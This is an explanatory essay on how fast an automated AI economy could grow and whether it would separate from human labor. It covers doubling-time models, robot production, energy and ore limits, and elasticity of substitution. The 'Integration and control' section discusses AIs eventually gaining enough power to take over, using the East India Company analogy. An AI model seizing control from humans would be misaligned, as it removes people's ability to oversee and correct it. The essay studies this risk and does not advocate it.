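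The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift would take if consumption stayed at today's level. Binder tracks progress by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. At current operating hours, utility output takes 4.3 years to double, and the next two doublings take 1.9 and 1.5 years. With round-the-clock staffing, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. If each investment also takes half a year to become productive and the economy saves at most half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with round-the-clock staffing.

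These results make Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from AI-directed human labor look optimistic. In Binder's model, energy output takes about five years to reach eight times its current level, even with complete automation, round-the-clock staffing and no construction delays. They may still be right if AI greatly improves technology or finds ways to use much less energy, because Binder's model allows neither. But forecasters shouldn't assume that yearly doublings begin the day AI becomes able to do all work.

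Robot production gives another idea of the starting speed. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly yearly production was doubling:

| Robot type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
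| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The trend would also soon run into a shortage of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every precision reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If production doubled every six months, it would reach that level in about two and a half years.

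A sudden rise in demand would help suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière found that in wartime production, the most comparable shocks made annual growth multipliers 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. US synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year in the Second World War, yet the industry took four years to build. Similar shocks would give drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Denain and Rivière think it is plausible that humanoid production would reach 5 to 10 million a year three years after a demand shock.

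Denain and Rivière's forecasts assume that ordinary people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots building robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots working about four years after full automation and hundreds of millions after eight, if factories run around the clock. The two approaches therefore roughly agree about the first few years, but Binder's hundreds of millions depend on robots building robots.

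In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in this scenario also doubles roughly every year, even during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. With so few people working, the robot workforce would have to roughly double every year too, unless each robot became much more productive. AI Futures Project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the growth rate reflects what its writers consider plausible and isn't separate evidence.

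### Ore, fuel and waste heat

Ores get poorer as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Because most of the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's machines and buildings would mean mining roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that the ore would fall to 0.37% copper in an economy twice today's size and 0.15% in one ten times today's size. Below about 0.1%, much of the remaining copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy.

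This slows growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals lengthen the doubling time by a week or two. But an economy that doubles every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years, and Binder thinks the estimates for copper are probably no longer reliable at that size. Using his growth rate for a full decade therefore assumes that the economy finds substitutes for whatever runs short.

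Oil would run short sooner. Making the machines and buildings for an economy twice today's size would take about half to two thirds of the remaining recoverable oil, and an economy five times the size would need more than exists. Switching to electricity avoids this but slows growth. With round-the-clock staffing, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using projected 2030 costs. Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of storage wasn't nearly enough for reliable solar power, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic.

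Energy can also limit growth in a simpler way, through the payback time of power plants. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this for each industry, and the whole economy can't grow faster than these times allow. If power plants had a payback time of two years, for example, growth could not exceed about 50% a year, however quickly robots assembled other robots.

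Researcher Carl Shulman has estimated how far growth could go before reaching the planet's limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5–10% of that sunlight would supply about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100, so machines as efficient as biology could give each person the equivalent of 50,000 brains or 10,000 human-sized robots.

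At $100 an hour, one brain-equivalent working nonstop would do almost $900,000 of work a year, so 50,000 would do more than $40 billion. Shulman's figure is over $50 billion. Like the six-week robot payback, these figures are based on today's prices. Nobody would pay $100 an hour for labor this abundant, so the number of workers is more useful than their dollar value.

Going from 10^13 to 10^16 watts is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take a decade if energy use doubled every year. Waste heat would then become a serious limit, because almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can release only so much before it becomes too hot to live on. Shulman expects this to push industry into space, where he estimates about two billion times as much energy is available.

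Shulman argues that construction could become a hundred or a thousand times faster because this has already happened. Humanity grew from about 10 million people with stone axes to 8 billion people producing vastly more. Each generation of builders is larger than the last, so the amount each builder has to build need not rise. This answers the objection that such quantities are absurd, but it doesn't show how quickly the increase could happen, because humans took thousands of years to multiply that much.

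### Doublings in weeks or days

The argument for much shorter doubling times relies partly on biology. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium can double in under ten minutes. Fruit flies also reproduce quickly, even though they are complex, with eyes, wings and brains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if people could build useful robots that reproduced as quickly as fruit flies, industry as a whole could grow about as fast. Shulman uses the same comparison when he suggests that doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate.

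Living things prove that fast self-reproduction is physically possible, but reproducing an industrial economy is harder. Duckweed builds itself from water, air and dissolved nutrients already around it, and it makes only more duckweed. A robot economy would have to collect and refine its materials, then make chips, motors and power plants. Duckweed also runs out of room. If it doubled every two days, a one-square-centimeter patch would cover a hectare in less than two months, and most ponds are much smaller than that. Biology is therefore better evidence about the physical limit than about what engineers could build soon after full automation.

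Davidson and Hadshar's other argument uses experience curves. As producers gain experience, the cost of a product typically falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If machines became cheaper to make in this way, the economy would need less capital per dollar of output, and each doubling of the economy would take less time than the last.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The doublings then take 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on, and the economy reaches weekly doublings after about 18 of them, or a little under five years. If each doubling takes only 10% less time, reaching weekly doublings takes about 38 doublings and almost ten years.

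The difference in total production is much larger. The 18 doublings on the 20% curve multiply production by roughly 200,000, while the 38 on the 10% curve multiply it by roughly 200 billion. Starting from 20 million robots that use a kilowatt each, the 20% curve leads to about 4 trillion robots, which would use 4 × 10^15 watts. That is hundreds of times current human energy use, but below Shulman's limit for the Earth. On the 10% curve, the robots would need about 20,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so growth would hit that limit long before doublings became weekly, unless the robots were far smaller or more efficient.

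## Testing whether an AI economy would be separate from the human one

The yearly doublings in Binder's model depend on machines doing all the work. If the economy still needed human workers, or parts that only humans could make, its growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people could supply them. An AI economy is decoupled if its growth no longer depends on human labor, human-made inputs or human buyers.

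Even if AIs and robots became able to run an economy without humans, they might still buy from human suppliers for years. Similarly, a country that could grow all its own food might import half of it because imports are cheaper.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) suggests forecasting when an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that if every human suddenly died, the AIs would have to maintain the power plants and buildings. For a while, they could make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build more datacenters and power plants. After enough growth, they would also need new science to replace the materials and energy sources that ran short.

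AIs could have all the necessary abilities without being self-sufficient. If people still built and maintained the power plants, the AIs might not be able to make enough robots in time to keep the grid running. Cotra thinks it's useful for the definition to depend on what people have actually automated, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

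A later Planned Obsolescence post measures automation by how much output an industry would lose without people. Today's farms would produce nothing without them. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce something, parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer.

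Even if AI reached adequacy in making chips, robots and power plants, it would be self-sufficient only if it could make them fast enough to replace those that wear out. If the chips and robots lasted five years, the machines would have to replace about a fifth of them each year to keep the AI population from shrinking. It may also be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would stop using human workers just to test it.

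### Two forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

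Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world usually take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots from a company called Starship deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The robots worked and the company grew, but they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations correctly 10 years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

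They also discussed a weaker milestone, in which an AI population depends on a small number of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and are told what to do by an AI. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he doubts people would put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

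### Hands and repairs

Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far less dexterous than people. Robots can dance fairly easily, but picking up something fragile takes exactly the right amount of force, which the many touch sensors in a human hand help people judge. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record the touch data a robot would need to learn from. But a robot may not need to copy the human hand. Some self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras can't do everything a human eye does, and a robot hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

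Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If she's right, better AI could make existing robots useful workers. She wonders whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the main problem is cost, which would probably fall as production grew. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. So poor hands might delay an AI economy but probably wouldn't prevent it.

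Repairs may be a more serious problem. A human body heals from minor injuries and can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, as in Binder's model, and works nonstop until it has to be replaced. If it lasts a year, it costs about $3.40 an hour. If it lasts a week, it costs about $180 an hour, far more than most human workers do.

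Robots could repair one another, but the repairs would have to be quick. If each robot needs 10 hours of another robot's time for every 100 hours it works, repairs take up a tenth of the fleet's labor. If it needs 100 hours, repairs take up all of it. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, said that organizing long-term maintenance was an "entirely separate" challenge from building a prototype and preparing it for mass production, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

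Cotra thinks AI might avoid these problems by inventing alternatives to ordinary robots, such as tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it might take decades.

### Knowledge in chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AIs would have to learn this before they could manage without people.

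Cotra replied that companies could train AIs on these tasks because automating them would be profitable, and that future AIs might also learn well enough to start out doing the tasks badly and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure automation would be profitable. It would save some salaries, but he thought most routine work in a chip factory was probably automated already, and he doubted that the factory would run much faster. Cotra and Collier replied that the value would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build factories in America.

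Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts at once, before they have taught anyone. An AI company could instead record their work for years and ask them about every unusual fault. This makes his estimate of decades too pessimistic for an industry that automates gradually. But the thought experiment is a good test of how far automation has gone, because a factory that still needs an expert's help once a month can't run without people.

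### The last 1% of every job

An AI economy also needs mines, ships, power lines and thousands of minor components. Lee pointed out that many of the human tasks in these industries are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles, pull cables through crawl spaces and fix whatever breaks at a mine in Chile. Lee expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of a typical job, with a person nearby to do the rest.

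Collier asked why anyone would bother to automate so many small tasks. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these tasks. Programmers once wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but later AI systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a broad range of examples. She thinks physical work will follow a similar pattern.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of their work leaves 300,000 people. Getting down to 3,000 requires 99.99% automation, the level that was hard to predict for Waymo. If the AI economy grows a hundredfold in the meantime, even 99.99% automation leaves 300,000. General-purpose robots might handle the remaining tasks all at once, but if they don't, the last fraction of a percent could take much longer than the first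 99%.

### How many robots there are

Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in all of 2025, according to an estimate in Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

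Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. If shipments double every year, though, a twofold error changes a forecast by only one year.

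Few of these robots are helping to make more robots. IT之家 reports that most of the recent growth came from robots serving customers in places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses are still mostly testing them. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) puts the number in operation at 5 million, up 9% in a year. The world's factories have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or about 66 employees per robot. Even South Korea, the most automated country by this measure, has about nine.

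Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion practical robots. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). If that number doubled every year, the total shipped from 2026 onwards would pass 100 million in 2036. The forecast in WAM is for 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2039.

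Both dates fall within Lee's range if it is counted from today. So Cotra and Lee may largely agree on how quickly factories can expand, and the bigger question is whether today's robots already count as the prototype. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra cares more about how much of the work of producing AI is done by machines of any kind.

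### Labor dependence

Labor dependence is the amount of human work needed to produce a unit of the AI economy's output, including work done by suppliers. A company's own payroll can greatly understate it. Suppose an AI company earns $100, pays its staff $10, spends $70 on chips, electricity and buildings, and keeps $20 for its owners. Its suppliers spend 30 cents of every dollar on wages and 40 cents on their own suppliers, who divide their income in the same way. Across the whole supply chain, the $70 pays for $35 of wages, so the company's output depends on $45 of human labor, of which its own payroll covers only $10.

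Each dollar the company spends on supplies then pays 30 cents in wages, plus 12 cents one step further up the supply chain, 4.8 cents after that, and so on, for a total of 50 cents. The $70 of supplies therefore includes $35 of human labor, and the company's labor dependence is 45% of its revenue. If it replaced all its staff with AI, its labor dependence would still be 35%.

There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of this figure for AI's whole supply chain. The Stanford lab's indicator for US electronics comes closest, and so far it shows no shift from labor to capital.

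Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited British growth much as human labor might limit an AI economy. The economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found that population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. If production had still needed as much land as before, land rents would have soared, but they hardly rose. This is probably because steam engines ran on coal, which takes up very little land, whereas firewood and animal feed take up a lot. Cities and early industry had been growing for about 200 years before total growth accelerated around 1800, when the economy found a substitute for land. Forecasters should therefore watch whether AI is becoming less dependent on human labor, as well as how fast it is growing.

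### When a small dependence stops growth

Labor dependence measured in dollars can be very low and still hide a limit. Suppose an AI economy needs an input that only humans can make, and starts by using 1% of the supply. The AI economy doubles every year, while the supply grows 3%. After t years,

share of supply used = 1% × (2 / 1.03)^t

This reaches 100% when t is ln 100 / ln(2 / 1.03), or about 7 years. The AI economy would be using only 28% of the supply after five years, so it would look almost independent for most of that time. Starting at 0.01% of the supply, a hundredth of the share assumed here, would only delay the limit to 14 years.

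Reducing the amount needed helps much more. If the AI economy halves its need per unit of output every year, its total use stays the same and it never runs out. The table shows the cases in between:

| Yearly fall in need per unit of output | Years until the supply runs out | Maximum growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 3% |
| 20% | 10 | 29% |
| 30% | 15 | 47% |
| 40% | 30 | 72% |
| 50% | Never | No limit from this input below 106% |

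Even after the AI economy has taken the entire supply of the input, it can grow 29% a year if it needs 20% less of that input per unit of output each year. That is almost ten times the growth rate of today's world economy. So an AI economy can grow very fast while still depending on humans, as long as its dependence keeps shrinking.

In practice the AI economy would reach the limit earlier, because people would want to keep some of the input for themselves. If they kept half, it would reach the limit about a year sooner. But as the input became scarce, its price would rise, which would encourage suppliers to make more and the AI economy to use less.

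Human labor may be such an input. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so if Cotra is right that AI needs tens of millions of people, it already uses about 1% of them. Without further automation, an AI economy that doubled every year would need every worker in the world in about seven years.

### A robot economy in the desert

Even if AIs and robots could do all the necessary work, they might not do it separately from the human economy. In his interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel imagined a city of robot factories in the desert, like a new Shenzhen, that built more robot factories and whatever laboratories it needed. The city might grow 10,000% a year, doubling about every eight weeks, while McDonald's and Home Depot carried on as usual.

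Erdil replied that the smallest economy that could sustain this loop is different from the most efficient one. He agreed that the smallest one could be much smaller than the world economy, but probably not as small as one city. Chip production depends on materials and equipment from all over the world, and rebuilding that entire supply chain in a desert would be extremely expensive. Besiroglu thought it would be much more efficient for AIs to use existing supply chains and markets than to set up on an island.

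The need for data is another reason for an AI economy to integrate with the human one. AI companies trained their models on text that people had put on the internet over about 30 years, and they would have struggled if they had had only a small fraction of it. Erdil expects that AI will need new data from real workplaces to learn new skills, which companies can collect by selling AI widely. Companies already do something similar when their chatbots show users two answers and ask which is better.

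A large economy also makes inventions practical. Edison's light bulb needed power plants and power lines before people could use it at home, and a producer needs enough customers to recover its development costs. Patel thought an AI economy could learn by building its own robots, possibly in a small part of the world. Erdil agreed that fast growth might start in a small area, as the Industrial Revolution did, but he expected it to spread.

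*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes an even more isolated economy, in which machines build up industry in space and depend less on Earth as they learn to make more of their own parts. Its forecast is that this would take several decades to a century, even with much better robots and planning. A desert would be a far easier place to start because trucks can reach it.

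### Trade costs and rules

How long an AI economy stays integrated with the human one depends partly on the cost of trading with humans. Suppose a human-run factory sells a part for $6, and transport and paperwork add $2. If the AI economy could make the part for $10, it would do better to buy it for $8. If its own cost fell to $5, it would probably make the part itself, unless its robots had something more valuable to do.

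A fast-growing economy loses more output from delays, which would be another reason to replace slow human suppliers. Patel added that AIs could be copies of one another, and that this would make it cheaper for them to trade among themselves than with people. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for integration is therefore convincing for the early years, when AI needs human suppliers for almost everything, but it applies less to an AI economy that has already doubled ten times.

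Regulation could lead the AI economy to separate from the human one sooner. If most countries restricted robots and factories, companies would have a reason to build in the few places that allowed them. Erdil thinks people overestimate the problem of regulation because they have seen it hold back housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight. None of those would have doubled the size of the economy, so governments gave up relatively little by restricting them. Besiroglu expects many voters to support AI because wages could stay high for a while and their homes and pensions would rise in value.

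Erdil thinks growth will vary more between jurisdictions than within them, and Besiroglu suggested that other countries might copy places like the United Arab Emirates if those places' rules suited AI. But a zone with lax rules isn't necessarily a separate economy. Shenzhen had special rules, and it grew by trading with the rest of the world.

### Integration and control

Patel also relayed a question from Kokotajlo, who cares less about whether the AI economy is separate than about when AIs will have more physical power than humans. The East India Company employed relatively few British people and depended on Indian workers. It traded with India's rulers for years before taking over much of the country.

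Erdil accepted that AIs would eventually be more powerful than people and could probably take over if they all chose to, but he noted that the US could easily invade Guatemala and doesn't. He argued that AIs that developed inside the human economy would rely on its laws and norms, and that if they already earned almost all the income, they would gain little by taking the rest. He also questioned whether AIs would act as a group, since young people don't unite against older people. Besiroglu added that war is wasteful, so AIs and humans would have good reason to negotiate. Patel replied that humans might have to accept a very bad deal.

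The East India Company gained its power through trade and local labor, so it is a counterexample to the idea that economic integration keeps people in control. It is also evidence against a separate AI economy, but it doesn't show that AIs would want to take over.

AI systems' dependence on humans could still give people some protection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that suffer occasional shocks, after which humans help restore them. Eliminating humans would endanger these systems unless they could restore themselves. But the East India Company needed Indian workers and ruled them anyway, so dependence mostly protects people against extinction rather than loss of control.

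### Who would buy the output

An economy without human workers might still need human customers. In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines one that needs neither. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and an automated investment fund buys its shares. Its batteries then go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, instead of into family cars. If every company did the same, the economy could grow enormously without producing anything for people.

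In Alexander's simplest example, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. This is possible in principle, since von Neumann's growth model also describes an economy that reinvests everything it makes.

But Alexander also explains why such a loop might never form. The first companies sold things to people, later companies sold things to those companies, and so on. People are also the original investors. Nobody has an obvious reason to pay for a loop that benefits no one, so one would probably have to form by accident. That could happen if, for example, there were 100 layers of companies between a mine and a consumer, and each layer's goals differed slightly from those of the layer it served. If every layer passed on 99% of the goals it received, only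 37% of what the consumer wanted would remain at the end.

Some people think human consumption will remain the purpose of the economy. They argue that AI tools have no desires, not even to stay switched on, so production makes sense only if people want the results. A commenter on Alexander's essay similarly argued that the owners of the first AIs would remain as extremely rich consumers, and that the economy could change only as fast as people put AIs in charge.

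Even if they are right about the purpose of the economy, consumption wouldn't necessarily keep growth slow. A machine economy that reinvests 90% of its output still leaves 10% for people, so its human owners could consume more every year while most companies sold mainly to other companies. In Binder's slowest case, the economy still doubles every three years with consumption included. Human demand would limit growth only if the owners decided they had enough.

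AIs could also become buyers. Alexander considers a philanthropist who sets up an automated organization to fund mathematics. He thinks it would have little influence if it held only 0.1% of the money. But its share could grow if it saved more than people did. If its wealth doubled every year while human wealth grew 50% a year, it would own half of all wealth after 24 years.

Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before people could build an economy around weaker AI. His essay is more useful for showing that human buyers could become less important without anyone planning it than as a forecast. For forecasting growth, dependence on human labor matters more than dependence on human buyers, because a few rich owners can buy an enormous amount but can't do much of the work.

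### A checklist for judging separation

An AI economy could be separate in some of these ways and dependent in others:

| What to check | Evidence of dependence | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain it | Millions, many of them experts | A few thousand, with little training |
| Output if people stopped working | Falls to nothing, or too low to replace worn-out machines | Enough to repair and expand everything |
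| Labor dependence, including suppliers | Stays level as output grows | Falls quickly each year |
| Inputs that only humans can make | Need per unit stays the same | Need per unit falls at least as fast as output grows |
| Repairs | People fix the robots and handle unusual faults | Robots do both with a small share of their time |
| Suppliers | Human-run companies provide parts that AIs can't make | AIs could replace any supplier within a few months |
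| Rules and access | Governments can cut off power, materials or trade | It has its own supplies in places that permit its growth |
| Owners and buyers | Investment would stop if people bought less | AIs own companies and buy most of the output |

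## Combining the systems in one forecast

An AI economy would probably depend on humans in some ways and not in others for many years. A forecast of world output therefore needs a slow-growing human part, a fast-growing AI part and an assumption about how their outputs combine. That assumption can matter more than either growth rate. In the example below, AI output doubles every year for ten years, and world growth ends up between 3% and 89%, depending on how the outputs combine.

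### A fast sector inside a slow economy

Suppose an AI sector makes up 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows 3%. Suppose also that the two outputs are perfect substitutes, which means that AI output can replace anything else people buy and never loses value as it becomes more common. World output is then the sum of the two:

| Year | AI sector | Everything else | AI's share | Growth over the next year |
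|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% | 53% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% | 89% |

If w is the AI sector's share of output, total growth is

growth = w × 100% + (1 − w) × 3%

Each year the ratio of AI output to all other output rises by a factor of 2 / 1.03, or about 1.94. Total economic growth passes 10% after 3.1 years and 30% after 5.5 years, and the AI sector makes up half the economy after 6.9 years. Total growth accelerates only because the faster-growing AI sector becomes a larger share of the economy.

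### How easily AI output replaces other things

Most goods lose value as they become abundant. Economists measure how quickly this happens with the elasticity of substitution, s. If AI output becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, people buy about s% more of it relative to everything else.

Turned around, this means that the relative price of AI output changes as (quantity ratio)^(−1/s), where the quantity ratio is AI output divided by everything else. Spending is price times quantity, so

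spending ratio changes as (quantity ratio)^((s − 1)/s)

In the example, the quantity ratio is about 28 times higher after five years. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the spending ratio falls by a factor of 28 and AI's share of spending drops from 1% to about 0.04%. The share drops because AI's relative price falls about 760-fold, which outweighs the increase in quantity. If s is 1, the exponent is zero and the falling price cancels the rising quantity, so AI's share stays at 1%.

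| Elasticity (s) | AI's share after 5 years | World growth after 5 years | AI's share after 10 years | World growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 22% | 24% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 22% | 21% |
| 1 | 1% | 3.7% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 3.0% | 0.001% | 3.0% |

With s at 0.5, even infinite AI output would raise world output by only about 1%. For example, if an AI could design houses instantly and for free, people would save what they now pay architects, but they would still need bricks, land and builders, so the number of houses would hardly change.

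### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Economists call a slower version of this problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or few people would become barbers. Haircuts therefore get more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep buying haircuts and other services that improve slowly, those services take up a growing share of spending, and the growth of the whole economy falls towards the growth of those services.

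In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same idea to the tasks that make up production. Either people or machines can do each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Every task is then a weak link, because a shortage of any one limits total output.

The two Stanford economists calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed:

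output multiplies by (1 / (1 − share))^(s/(1 − s))

The share here is how much of GDP currently pays for those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third, on the rough assumption that it earns half of all labor income. The formula gives these results:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
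|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Small differences in s matter enormously once machines do nearly everything. They matter much less while machines do only a little.

The evidence for 0.3 is indirect. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

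That fall suggests an elasticity below 1, but the fall is surprisingly small. Suppose computing has grown a thousandfold relative to everything else since 2000. Putting the two shares into the spending formula then gives an elasticity of about 0.95. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would have fallen almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain why it fell so little, because computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their share. But a forecaster who treats AI as a single sector needs an elasticity that already includes the effect of those new tasks, and the history of computers suggests it is closer to 1 than to 0.3.

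### How quickly the weak links disappear

Weak links slow growth only until machines take them over. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. The economy benefits from this mainly when machines take on more tasks. If US businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as much.

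These estimates depend on a history of automation that the economists obtained by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines were doing in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what this history implies, the estimated minimum advantage of machines in the private business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. So the conclusion that automation matters is more reliable than the specific estimates.

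Jones and Tonetti then simulate a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. They run it at two speeds:

- If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration.
- If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

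The difference comes down to how quickly people run out of tasks. Let x be the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the main version of the model, the strength of the feedback is roughly

strength = (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

Here 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks, 1.43 is 1 / (1 − 0.3), and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth explodes if the strength is above 1, which requires x to be above about 1.75%. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7% for private business and 4% for computers, so their slow scenario is just below the threshold. Its growth rate eventually approaches 19% a year, but takes far longer than a century to get there.

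*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. The paper adds that weak links could both delay AI's benefits and make AI more dangerous, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can hurt the whole economy.

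Critics mostly accept this logic but expect the links to disappear sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that research in Jones and Tonetti's model improves productivity by a fixed rule across all tasks. In practice, a task that held back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so companies would direct their research at it. Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI and could make up for the slow growth of the human workforce. He acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

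Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. It puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by then, which is higher than in the March 2026 draft but less than half of the 30% it forecasts.

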